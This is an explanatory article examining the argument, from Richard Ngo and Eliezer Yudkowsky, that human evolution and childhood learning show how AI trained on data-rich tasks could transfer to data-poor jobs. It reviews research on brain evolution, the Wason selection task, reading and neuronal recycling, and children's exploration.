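# Human evolution and childhood learning as an analogy for training general AI systems

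## What is the argument from human development to AI?

The argument from human development to AI is an analogy between how people become able to do modern work and how developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that performs at human level across a wide range of tasks, including ones with little training data. Accountants, surgeons and company directors hold jobs that did not exist while natural selection was shaping the human brain, and hardly any of them practised those jobs as children. They do these jobs by reusing abilities they acquired in other ways. Some AI forecasters infer that an AI system could likewise train on tasks with plentiful data and then do very different, economically valuable work.

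Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, set out the argument in the 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*, which he later discussed in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published a related argument in 2017. The argument matters for forecasting which jobs AI will automate and when. If skills carry over from one kind of task to another, a shortage of training data for a job does little to protect it from automation. If they don't, developers have to collect examples or build a simulation for each kind of work, and jobs where they can do neither will take longer to automate.

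### Training and transfer

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, scores the output and changes the parameters slightly to improve the score. The resulting network is called a model. Training for language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, begins with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score or reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero used it to become a superhuman player of chess and Go by playing against itself.

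The training distribution is the range of situations and tasks from which a system's training examples come. Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance or learning speed in another. It is called near transfer if the tasks are similar, such as two card games, and far transfer if they are different, such as playing a card game and managing a hospital. After training, a model can still improve at an unfamiliar task in two ways. In in-context learning, the model improves by using information in its input, such as a few worked examples, with no change to its parameters. In continual learning, the system keeps learning during use and retains what it learned.

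### Two ways to build a capable system

Ngo starts by contrasting two approaches to AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task they want it to do well. He compares this to electricity, a general technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use. The reinforcement-learning agents of the time that played StarCraft, Dota or Go fit this approach, since each performed well only at the game in which it had enormous experience. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses its experience of other tasks to do new ones with little task-specific training. Ngo's example is GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word in text and then achieved the best results of its day on several other language tasks without further training on them.

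Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because nobody has a principled way to count tasks. For example, AlphaZero trained against copies of itself and then played humans, whose style is different. This could count as one task, or as two tasks with transfer between them. But the two kinds of play are similar, and Ngo is interested in transfer between much less similar tasks.

He also expected the task-based approach to work well wherever data is plentiful. In 2020 he was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if developers could gather the right data. His case for generalisation is therefore about the jobs that the task-based approach would not automate.

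### Ngo's argument, step by step

The argument runs as follows.

1. Evolution gave the human species general cognitive skills, among them rapid learning, sensory and motor processing, and social skills.
2. Childhood refined those skills and added spoken and written language, along with detailed knowledge of modern society.
3. Almost all of this learning took place on tasks unlike the paid work that adults do.
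4. Adults do that work well all the same, and they can do so only by reusing the skills and knowledge they already had.
5. Developers could train an AI system on data-rich tasks until it acquired skills of similar generality.
6. That system could then do data-poor tasks, including ones on which nobody could have trained it directly.

Ngo puts "trained" in quotation marks when describing how evolution and childhood shaped people, and the parallel with machine training rests on that metaphor. Steps 1 to 4 are claims about people, which biologists, psychologists and economic historians can check. Steps 5 and 6 apply the conclusion to machines, and facts about people can't establish them without a further reason to think that machine training resembles human development in the ways that matter.

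Among the skills that people reuse, Ngo gives most weight to abstraction, the ability to extract common structure from different situations. Someone who sees that a hospital queue and a factory backlog have the same structure can handle the second without learning it from scratch. Communication and an understanding of other minds let people share what they have worked out. According to Ngo, these abilities are why humans make great progress over years or decades, without waiting for evolution to adapt them over many lifetimes.

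Ngo's main example of a job with little training data is that of a chief executive. Setting a company's strategy, choosing whom to hire and writing speeches all depend on the company's industry, size, location and culture, on its competitors and on governments, and on how all of these will change over decades. Developers can simulate a board game exactly and let a system play it millions of times, but Ngo thinks it is virtually impossible to simulate that much of the world well enough to generate training data in bulk. There are also far too few real chief executives to supply the data, since reinforcement learning often needs billions of training steps for much simpler tasks.

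Ngo suggests that developers might use reinforcement learning to train an agent to follow instructions in a simulated world, rather than training it directly on work such as running a company. The simulation could differ greatly from reality and still teach the agent to plan and to learn, and the agent might then adapt quickly to real tasks. The ancestral environment, meaning the range of conditions in which natural selection shaped the human lineage, also differed greatly from the modern world, but some people become good chief executives with little further training. Ngo extends the point to scientists, entrepreneurs and policymakers. He does not rule out that a vast research effort could train a system on such work directly, but he expected the generalisation-based approach to succeed first. Other writers have since pressed the case for direct training much harder.

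Ngo later clarified that "little further training" may mean weeks or months of the learner's time, but not centuries. This makes the argument much more modest than it can sound. It does not require an AI to be competent at a new task immediately, just as nobody expects a new chief executive to be competent on the first day.

### Two measures of transfer

Ngo's clarification separates two quantities that discussions of transfer often run together. First-attempt transfer is how well a learner does on a new task before any practice on it. Practice savings are the share of practice on the new task that earlier learning makes unnecessary:

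S = (practice from scratch − practice after other learning) / practice from scratch

Suppose a learner with no relevant background needs 1,000 trials to reach a given standard, and a learner who has already mastered some other task needs 250. Then S = (1,000 − 250) / 1,000 = 75%. S is still 75% if the experienced learner fails the first attempt completely, although a test that stopped after that attempt would show no transfer. If old habits interfere and the experienced learner needs 1,200 trials, S is −20%.

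The formula doesn't count the earlier learning, which for humans includes childhood and, according to Ngo, all of human evolution. It also doesn't measure how much practice remains, which is what matters for a data-poor job. If a task would take a billion training steps from scratch, a 75% saving still leaves 250 million, and no company could let a system make 250 million strategic decisions in order to learn from them. If a task would take a learner 200 years, the same saving leaves 50 years, while a 99.9% saving leaves about ten weeks, which is within Ngo's limit. His argument therefore requires very high practice savings on work like a chief executive's, but it can hold even if first attempts are poor.

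Other descriptions of general intelligence give the two measures different weights. In the interview with Filan, Ngo described it in three ways: dealing with a wide range of environments, picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. Picking up a task from a couple of demonstrations requires very high practice savings. Yudkowsky focuses almost entirely on learning. In the *Full Transcript* of his 2023 appearance on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, he explained a mind's generality by how much retraining it needs before it can do something new.

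### Yudkowsky's version

An early statement of the argument is Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, had argued that all intelligence is specialised. An octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, and a human at the problem of being human. Yudkowsky answered that the human problem is much broader, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". He argued that the human brain works in many environments for which natural selection never optimised it, because those environments share deep regularities with the ones where it evolved. For example, past experience is a guide to the future on the Moon as well as on Earth.

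Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when one averages over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied with a coin. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, estimates the chance of heads on the next flip, after M heads and N tails, as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before any flips and at 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A fixed rule might instead always put it at 73%. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, the fixed rule is right from the first flip, while Laplace's rule starts at 50%, is probably roughly right within a dozen flips, and comes close to 73% after a couple of hundred. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, Laplace's rule approaches that figure, while the fixed rule stays badly wrong. A person is more general than either rule and will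 notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-in-three chance of heads. The theorem does not stop one learner from being more general than another in practice, because the real world has regularities. In a world without them, none of these learners would beat guessing.

The coin example also shows why the choice of measure matters. The specialised rule does better on the first flip of the 73% coin. The general rule's advantage is in what it can learn, which a comparison of first attempts would not show.

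Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, restated the argument in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that human ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than building a spear, yet people build skyscrapers and Moon rockets. Genes cannot have encoded knowledge of rockets, because no ancestor worked with one, so the ability must come from being able to learn about unfamiliar domains. They conclude that a mind's generality should be judged by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. They concede that no mature formal theory of generality exists, and that they cannot say how to quantify the range of environments and challenges it covers.

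On Bankless, Yudkowsky said that fully general minds would be as good at programming as at running or throwing, and that humans are not. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a written response to that interview, disputes this, arguing that evolution gave people a learning process rather than a set of specific cognitive abilities. The disagreement matters for the first step of Ngo's argument. If evolution supplied mainly a learning process, the tasks that ancestors faced matter less, and an AI developer might need only a good enough learning process and enough experience. If evolution supplied many specific abilities that are also useful in offices, developers would have to reproduce those abilities or find substitutes.

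The two versions also explain different people's achievements. Ngo's explains how individuals, including ordinary professionals, learn existing jobs. The other explains a Moon landing, which is the work of a few exceptional inventors and a very large organisation, building on centuries of other people's discoveries. Yudkowsky came close to this point in a 2021 online debate with Ngo. Ngo asked what a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence could clearly do that GPT-3 could not, and Yudkowsky suggested inventing the hand axe before anyone had seen one. When Ngo asked whether such people really invent hand axes, Yudkowsky did not insist that they do. He added that if only the least able tenth of humanity had existed, science might have taken a very long time to appear, or might never have done so. The Moon landing is therefore good evidence of what the human species can achieve, but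 weaker evidence of what a typical brain can do with a few months of practice.

Yudkowsky also draws on human evolution to discuss the separate question of whether an AI system's goals would match the ones its developers trained it to pursue.

### How much the argument claims

People who use the analogy may be making any of three claims: that a machine could be general in the way humans are, that training on different kinds of tasks tends to produce this generality, or that current machine learning will produce it soon. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs more evidence.

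A single example is nearly enough to show that general intelligence is possible. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and the highly abstract mathematics of category theory, despite "literally zero selection pressure" to solve problems in either field. Brains are physical systems, so at least one physical system has this property. A sceptic can still reply that some peculiarity of brains or of the ancestral environment, such as a social arms race among early humans, was essential. Ngo answers that developers could recreate most such features in artificial training environments and artificial networks. A few, such as quantum effects in neurons, would be very hard to simulate, but he thinks the brain is too messy an environment for intelligence to depend on them. The reference article *general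 intelligence* notes that the ability to work on a very wide variety of problems doesn't guarantee human-level performance overall, so a machine might have one without the other, even though they go together in people.

The claim that training on different tasks *tends* to produce generality is about how often this happens, and the human species is a single case. Ngo is cautious here, writing that people were fortunate that their skills were not too specific to the ancestral environment. If luck played a large part, another learner with equally varied training might end up with narrow skills.

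The claim needs a mechanism, and Ngo has suggested one. He told Filan that a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but needs something that gets "more out of less" when it faces a wide range of environments, long tasks or scarce data. In an earlier part of the 2021 debate, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he described a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, along which a system has to start understanding patterns at a higher level of abstraction to memorise more and more of them. Yudkowsky had called GPT-3 a shallow memoriser of patterns, and held that a system could become very fluent this way without becoming able to do science.

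Yudkowsky and Soares compare two ways of learning to get around a town. Alice, who has just moved there, memorises her routes to the shops and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere. Training that tested only three routes would not favour Beth's method over Alice's. Training on thousands of routes might, if a map is easier to learn than the full list. Any tendency for training to produce general methods therefore depends on how varied the training is and how much the system can memorise. The human record cannot settle whether AI systems have this tendency, so it has to be tested by experiments on those systems.

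The claim about timing has the least basis in human history. Ngo's 2020 argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, and he set the question aside. Two years later he told Filan that he largely deferred to a report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, whose median estimate he recalled as about 2045 or 2050. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls powerful AI by 2030 plausible but expresses high uncertainty. Neither date follows from the fact that people can do jobs their ancestors never did. A forecaster also needs premises about computing power, algorithms and data. Ngo offered one when he told Filan that neural networks had kept improving for some seventy years as researchers gave them more computation. He thought that anyone who considers human-like generality unlikely in networks with as much computing power as a human brain, or as all human brains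 together, should give a specific reason why networks would be so much less efficient than brains.

Yudkowsky uses the Moon example but rejects biological comparisons of that quantitative kind. In the 2021 debate he argued that brains and computers use energy so differently that the consumption of one is almost no guide to that of the other, and that estimates of the computation an AGI would need have no better basis. Ngo said he had once found it fairly compelling to infer from humanity's rapid rise that AI would rise rapidly too, but found it less so after studying the details. He had concluded that a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human rise, and that the training of AI systems would contain nothing like it. Yudkowsky replied that the history of AI would have sharp thresholds of its own.

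## What did natural selection shape human minds to do?

The third step of Ngo's argument is that evolution and childhood shaped people on tasks unlike the work adults do for pay. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, raised the point about evolution in 1870. He asked why hunter-gatherers had brains capable of higher mathematics. They had no mathematics to do, so natural selection had no obvious way of favouring those who would have been good at it.

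### Wallace's puzzle and exaptation

Wallace, in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, started from the principle that selection gives a species only what it needs to compete and never develops an organ for future use. By his figures, the brain volumes of apes, foraging peoples and Europeans stood in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32. Yet he believed that foraging life required little more thought than a wolf's or a jaguar's, and that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for it. He called the forager's brain "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor" and concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, as a breeder guides the development of cattle.

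Wallace believed that foragers had no words for abstract ideas and no foresight beyond their simplest needs, a view that owed a lot to the racial prejudices of his time. Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), answers that foraging takes a great deal of intelligence, and quotes a description of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They fill the burrow with smoke by burning crust from old termite nests, which burns slowly and smokes heavily, then seal any other holes where the smoke emerges. On one hunt, after digging had failed several times, a man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear the knot and dig in the right place. Pinker counts this as reasoning about animals, physics and geometry, partly passed down from earlier generations and partly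 improvised.

Wallace's other premise, that selection never produces an organ with powers beyond its present use, is no better supported. An 1871 reply, *Man and Natural Selection*, pointed out that people train many animals to do things outside their habitual behaviour, so spare capacity is common in nature. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba named the wider phenomenon in *Exaptation—A Missing Term in the Science of Form*. An exaptation is a trait that now serves a use other than the one for which selection favoured it. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any of them flew. Gould and Vrba also included by-products that had no function at first, such as the gaps between a young mammal's skull bones. These gaps make birth easier, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have them too.

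If mathematical ability is an exaptation, a new use of a brain that evolved for other reasons, then explaining it doesn't require the superior intelligence that Wallace proposed. But the term only describes what happened to a trait. It doesn't predict which traits will have new uses, or how well they will serve them. A mole's forelimbs, for example, are superb for digging and poor for most other things. To judge how far modern work departs from the original uses of human abilities, we need to know what those uses were.

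### Rival accounts of what selection favoured

The ecological account is that natural selection favoured large brains because they helped people find, catch and process food. Foraging takes skill. Pinker cites figures from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan showing that men in foraging societies eat more calories than they produce until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32 and holds up until 45. Tools are part of this account, and *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* proposes a feedback loop in which people used new skills to alter their habitats, and the altered habitats then favoured further changes in the brain.

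Pinker's account builds on an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that is harmed by losing it, so plants evolve poisons, and prey animals evolve speed or armour. These defences take many generations to evolve, but people can devise a trap, a way of removing a poison or a coordinated hunt within one lifetime, so the plants and animals they eat cannot evolve fast enough to keep up. Pinker calls this way of living the cognitive niche. He argues that it favoured causal reasoning, cooperation with non-relatives and grammatical language together, since each makes the others more valuable. Know-how, for instance, is worth more to someone who can trade it.

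According to social accounts, the hard problems that shaped human minds came from other people. People who could form alliances, read intentions and detect lies did better than those who couldn't, but their rivals were becoming more intelligent too. This could have led to an arms race in which every gain in intelligence raised the standard for everyone else. A less competitive version emphasizes the demands of working together.

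A fourth group of theories gives the central role to learning from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled brains as stores for information that individuals either work out for themselves or pick up from others. Other species have most of the abilities that support human culture, such as teaching, but to a lesser degree. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that these abilities are more developed in humans because foraging made people depend on know-how from earlier generations, which strengthened selection for passing it on.

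Researchers usually test these theories by comparing species, and the results are mixed. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that primate brain size correlates with ecological factors, especially diet, but they also found some evidence for a link with sociality. In carnivores, the best predictor was home range size. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* examined areas that primates use for planning and self-control. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicted whole-brain size. Population density, a rough measure of social complexity, predicted whole-brain size less well, but it mattered about as much as travel distance for one of the regions, the frontal pole.

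Such correlations don't show the direction of cause. Living in large groups may favour large brains, or large brains may make large groups possible. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* treats each as influencing the other, and adds that research on social causes lags behind research on foraging. The ecological account may therefore seem stronger partly because researchers have studied it more.

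### A model of brain growth

The biologists González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get at causes by building a mathematical model. Each simulated female divides her energy between growing brain tissue, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Her brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills, and the skills help her to obtain more energy. She does this by meeting four kinds of challenge:

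- ecological, in which she works alone against nature
- cooperative, in which she and a partner work against nature
- competition between individuals, in which she faces one other person
- competition between groups, in which her pair faces another pair

González-Forero and Gardner based their model's figure for the energy that brain tissue uses on measurements of people. They let the growth strategy evolve under different mixtures of challenges and looked for the mixture that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies. The best fit was about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. This mixture produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, close to the average woman's 1.3 kg.

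In this model, ecological challenges made brains larger and cooperation made them smaller, because a partner's skills can substitute for one's own. Competition between individuals tended to produce larger brains and smaller bodies than people have. Frequent competition could also stop brain growth altogether, because clever rivals made energy so hard to win that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and the simulated females reproduced early instead. These results are some evidence against the suggestion, which Ngo considered, that general intelligence could not have arisen without a social arms race. They are weaker evidence about social ability itself, since González-Forero and Gardner note that so much cooperation could have shaped how people think without enlarging their brains.

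In González-Forero and Gardner's model, brains of human size evolved only when individuals kept benefiting from learning as their skill increased. They suggest that culture might explain this, because a skilled person can go on learning from what others know. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the anthropologist McElreath (2018) welcomed the method but pointed out that the model contains no cultural dynamics, so any link to culture is speculative. He also noted that some of its predictions are sensitive to details such as how skill affects reproductive success.

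The percentages are the settings that made the model's adults match real ones, not estimates of how human ancestors spent their time, so the match cannot confirm them. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), a later review, reports that the modellers also adjusted several other settings by hand to fit the human pattern of growth. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data for checking the percentages, and they find mismatches with fossils. The simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early, and the brain size of the simulated *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and nearly a kilogram.

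Further work also changed the interpretation. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed the model's evolution step by step and found no direct selection for brain size or skill. Selection acted directly only on the number of mature egg follicles, which determines fertility in the model. Under demanding ecological conditions, the genetic changes that raised follicle numbers later in life also enlarged the brain as a by-product. Other researchers had earlier concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the increase, but they assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant.

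The by-product result follows partly from González-Forero's assumptions that survival is constant and that only follicles directly affect fertility. Even as a by-product, the simulated brain is useful because it stores the skills that bring in food. A more serious limit here is that every version of the model treats skill as a single quantity, so the model can't show whether selection favoured one general ability or many specialised ones.

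### Specialised abilities and general intelligence

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argue that natural selection gave human minds many specialised abilities. Ancestral humans faced recurring problems, such as choosing a mate, avoiding predators and catching people who cheat on a bargain, and each had a different standard of success. Cosmides and Tooby think a learner with no built-in guidance would face too many possibilities to solve these problems in time, so selection should have produced a dedicated mechanism for each.

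Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the player has to turn over only the cards that could break it. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right. Most people get it right when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and the cards show two people's drinks and two other people's ages. They check the beer drinker and the underage person.

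Familiarity with drinking laws could explain the difference, so Cosmides, in *The Logic of Social Exchange* (1989), invented a tribe in which a man must have a tattoo to eat cassava root. About three-quarters of participants chose the logically correct cards, which were also the ones that would expose a man who ate without a tattoo. Far fewer chose correctly for equally strange rules that involved no bargain. Cosmides then reversed the rule, so that a man with a tattoo must eat cassava root. Most people were still looking for cheats and picked the same cards, although these were now logically wrong.

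Critics offered broader explanations. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already proposed that people learn general rules about permission and obligation from everyday life. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people do well whenever the wording draws attention to the case that would break the rule, and they got most participants to answer correctly on rules unrelated to bargains. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that enforcing a law and testing whether a statement is true are different tasks, so there is no reason to expect equal scores. In 2002, however, Valerie Stone, Cosmides and colleagues described a patient whose brain damage had impaired his reasoning about bargains much more than his reasoning about safety precautions. This fits the idea that the brain handles the two separately, but the evidence comes from a single patient.

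The experiments are good evidence that reasoning depends heavily on its subject matter, but only suggestive evidence that humans evolved a cheat detector. The first finding may matter more for the argument about AI. The vowel rule and the beer rule have the same logical structure, yet people who easily handle the beer rule often fail with the vowel rule. So even on a four-card puzzle, most adults fail at abstraction, the skill Ngo gives the most weight.

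The case for general intelligence starts with evidence from other animals. In *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed studies in which individual rodents or primates took several kinds of cognitive test. The results were consistent with a general ability that affects performance on many tasks, although they wanted stronger checks, especially in primates. If mice have some general intelligence, it is much older than the human lineage. People's scores on different cognitive tests also correlate, but researchers dispute what that implies about the human mind.

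Burkart and her colleagues also explain how a general learner can look specialised. Some abilities develop almost automatically, with fixed content. Others, such as driving, take effort to learn but become quick and automatic with practice. The researchers call these practised abilities secondary modules and conclude that minds contain both kinds. A fast, specialised skill in an adult is therefore poor evidence that evolution built it, because the skill may come from practice, as reading most clearly does.

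### Reading as a case of reuse

Writing is little more than 5,000 years old, and until recently most people never learned to read, so selection has had almost no chance to shape the brain for reading. Yet in practised readers, written words strongly activate a small patch of visual cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area. It lies in nearly the same place in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese.

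Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explained this in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007) with a hypothesis they call neuronal recycling. A new cultural skill has to use circuits whose inherited function is already close to the one required and which are flexible enough to change. Learning then retunes those circuits, but their earlier organisation never disappears completely, and it limits what people can learn and how easily. For reading, the patch belongs to a system that recognises objects and faces. It is good at processing fine detail and the junctions where lines meet, and it has connections to the language areas. Learning to read tunes it to letters, then to strings of letters, and links these to the sounds of speech.

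Brain imaging supports much of this account. In a 2010 study, Dehaene, Felipe Pegado and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and the rest had learned as children. The better a person read, the more strongly the patch responded to written words, and this held for people who had learned as adults. In a 2016 study, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections of the visual cortex at five predicted where each child's word area would later appear.

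It is less clear whether learning to read displaces an older skill. In the 2010 study, better readers had a slightly weaker response to faces in the same patch, which suggests that reading and face recognition compete for space. A 2019 study by Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues compared adults in India who read the Devanagari script with adults who could not read, and found no such weakening.

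Evolved object recognition makes one part of reading harder. Primate vision treats mirror images as the same object, since a leopard facing left is the same animal as one facing right, but readers have to tell b from d. Children often confuse the two and write letters backwards, and they have to unlearn for letters a habit that is useful almost everywhere else. Earlier visual experience probably increases the practice they need for this part of the task. Scripts have also adapted to readers. Mark Changizi and colleagues found in 2006 that writing systems around the world use line junctions about as often as those junctions occur in natural scenes.

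Reading is strong evidence that people can reuse old abilities for a task that no ancestor faced. But those abilities give people almost no skill at reading on the first attempt. An adult who has never been taught can't read a word, and children need years of instruction. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* attributes skills such as reading and mathematics largely to the learning environments that people build, on top of fairly small evolved changes in attention, working memory, self-control and social tolerance.

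### How much of a chief executive's job is new?

Running a company, Ngo's main example, involves many tasks, some much newer than others. The ratings below are judgements based on how foraging peoples live, because nobody can observe the ancestral environment directly.

| Part of the job | Nearest ancestral counterpart | Closeness | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading | Winning support in a band or alliance | Close | Mass audiences, writing, strangers |
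| Judging people | Gossip and memory of who helped, cheated or hunted well | Close | CVs, formal references, brief contact |
| Planning | Organising a hunt or a seasonal move | Partial | Horizons of years, thousands of people |
| Accounting | Keeping track of debts and favours | Distant | Exact arithmetic, written records, money |
| Reading statistics | Remembering how often something happened | Distant | Percentages, samples, probability theory |

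Pinker's description of forager life closely covers the first two rows. To cooperate with non-relatives, people must learn who is competent, honest and generous, and maintain their own reputation for these qualities. He also describes hunters spreading out across a landscape to drive game. This takes planning and coordination, but for a much smaller group and over a much shorter time than a company's strategy.

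Accounting has a weaker evolved basis. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues tested speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with no number words beyond about five. The speakers could compare and add large groups of dots approximately, about as well as French adults, but they did poorly at exact subtraction with numbers above four or five. So people share a rough sense of quantity, while exact arithmetic seems to need number words or some other counting system. This partly answers Wallace's question, since foragers had some use for number, though not for algebra.

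Statistical reasoning may also have an old foundation. In 1996 Cosmides and Tooby gave people a medical problem in which one person in 1,000 has a disease and a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, because roughly 50 healthy people test positive for every sick one. Only 12% of participants found the answer when the problem used percentages, but 76% did when it gave counts of people. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that the mind evolved to handle frequencies, which foragers would encounter. Critics replied that counts make it easier to see which groups are subsets of others. On either explanation, the modern notation makes the problem harder, and people need training to overcome that difficulty.

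Ngo chose the chief executive as an example because the job lacks training data, but the example is awkward. Evolution had already prepared humans for many of the parts that are hardest to turn into data, such as persuading people and deciding whom to trust. Someone who becomes a good chief executive with little further training may therefore be showing near transfer on much of the job. An AI system that learned to plan in a simulated world without other minds would lack that preparation. Accountants and statisticians are better examples of far transfer, but they need long formal training.

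How different ancestral and modern tasks are also depends on how we describe them. Using a spear has little in common with using a spreadsheet. But if Pinker is right about the cognitive niche, ancestral humans constantly had to work out unfamiliar plants, animals and places within a lifetime, and a hunter entering a new valley faced a problem somewhat like that of an executive entering a new market. Selection would then have favoured the ability to learn new tasks, and people's ability to learn modern ones would be less surprising and less a matter of luck. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, the overlap lies in particular abilities, such as spotting cheats. A forecaster would then have to ask which of those abilities each job uses and whether anything in an AI system's training could supply them.

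## How far do childhood learning and practised skills carry over to adult work?

Natural selection supplied some abilities, but nobody is born able to keep accounts or run a company. The rest of the preparation comes from childhood, school and work, and according to Ngo most of it has little in common with adult jobs. Psychologists have run experiments since 1901 on how far learning carries over to different tasks, and have mostly found less transfer than his argument might suggest.

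### What childhood trains

Humans take an unusually long time to grow up. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, but children in foraging societies can't support themselves until they are at least 15. Children also need a lot of food to fuel their brains, which at age four use more than 60% of the calories the body burns at rest, compared with about 20% in adults. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik (2020) argues that a childhood that takes so much time and food probably has a benefit, and that the benefit is a protected period for exploring.

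Her account starts from a dilemma that also arises in reinforcement learning. Someone choosing a restaurant can return to a favourite, which guarantees a decent meal but no new information, or try an unknown one, which may be worse but might become a new favourite. Nobody can calculate the perfect balance in a realistically complex environment. But good rules of thumb usually have the learner explore first and exploit later, because learners know least at the start and have the most time left to use what they discover.

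The same trade-off applies to ideas. A learner who only makes small improvements to a current explanation can end up with one that is better than all similar explanations but much worse than a very different one. Computer scientists avoid this with simulated annealing, a technique named after the heating and slow cooling of metal. The search begins with large random jumps and gradually shifts to small adjustments. Gopnik thinks childhood is the early, hot phase of such a search. Young children are impulsive, unfocused and bad at planning, which makes them poor at getting things done but good at finding unlikely possibilities. Chickens, by contrast, hatch with narrow abilities that already work and mature quickly, which suits a predictable environment. Exploration is more useful to a species that keeps moving to new places and changing its own surroundings.

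Experiments support part of this account. According to *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, several studies have found that children and adolescents explore more than adults, but researchers don't know why, and it may simply be because children know less. In *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration*, two groups of about 80 children played a game in which they could give up a likely reward to learn about another option. Those who reported more unpredictable childhoods did this less often. The result fits Gopnik's view that exploration depends on adult protection, although it is only a correlation.

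The main rival view is that childhood trains people for adult foraging. Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues call the strength and skill that children build up "embodied capital". *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* explains that, in this theory, young people spend years developing the abilities to get hard-to-obtain, high-calorie foods. Using these abilities as adults makes up for the long preparation, because they can feed larger families and reduce their own risk of death. Gopnik objects that such theories assume children's minds work in basically the same way as adults'.

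If childhood is an apprenticeship in foraging, hunting records should show roughly how long it takes. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) combines about 23,000 records from more than 1,800 hunters at 40 sites to estimate how skill changes with age, allowing for the labour and technology that went into each hunt. The average hunter has 89% of his peak skill at 18, peaks at 33, and falls below 89% again only after 56. The average peak age varies by site, from about 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia.

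Embodied capital theory assumed a later and sharper peak. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* suggests that the theory may need revising, partly because a study found that the Tsimane of Bolivia had acquired most of their skills by age 20. The most difficult skills still take longer. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* concludes that children can gather plants, make simple tools and hunt small animals by the end of late childhood, but learn big-game hunting only in their last years of childhood or as adults. In one study of the Tsimane, kill rates did not peak until age 39.

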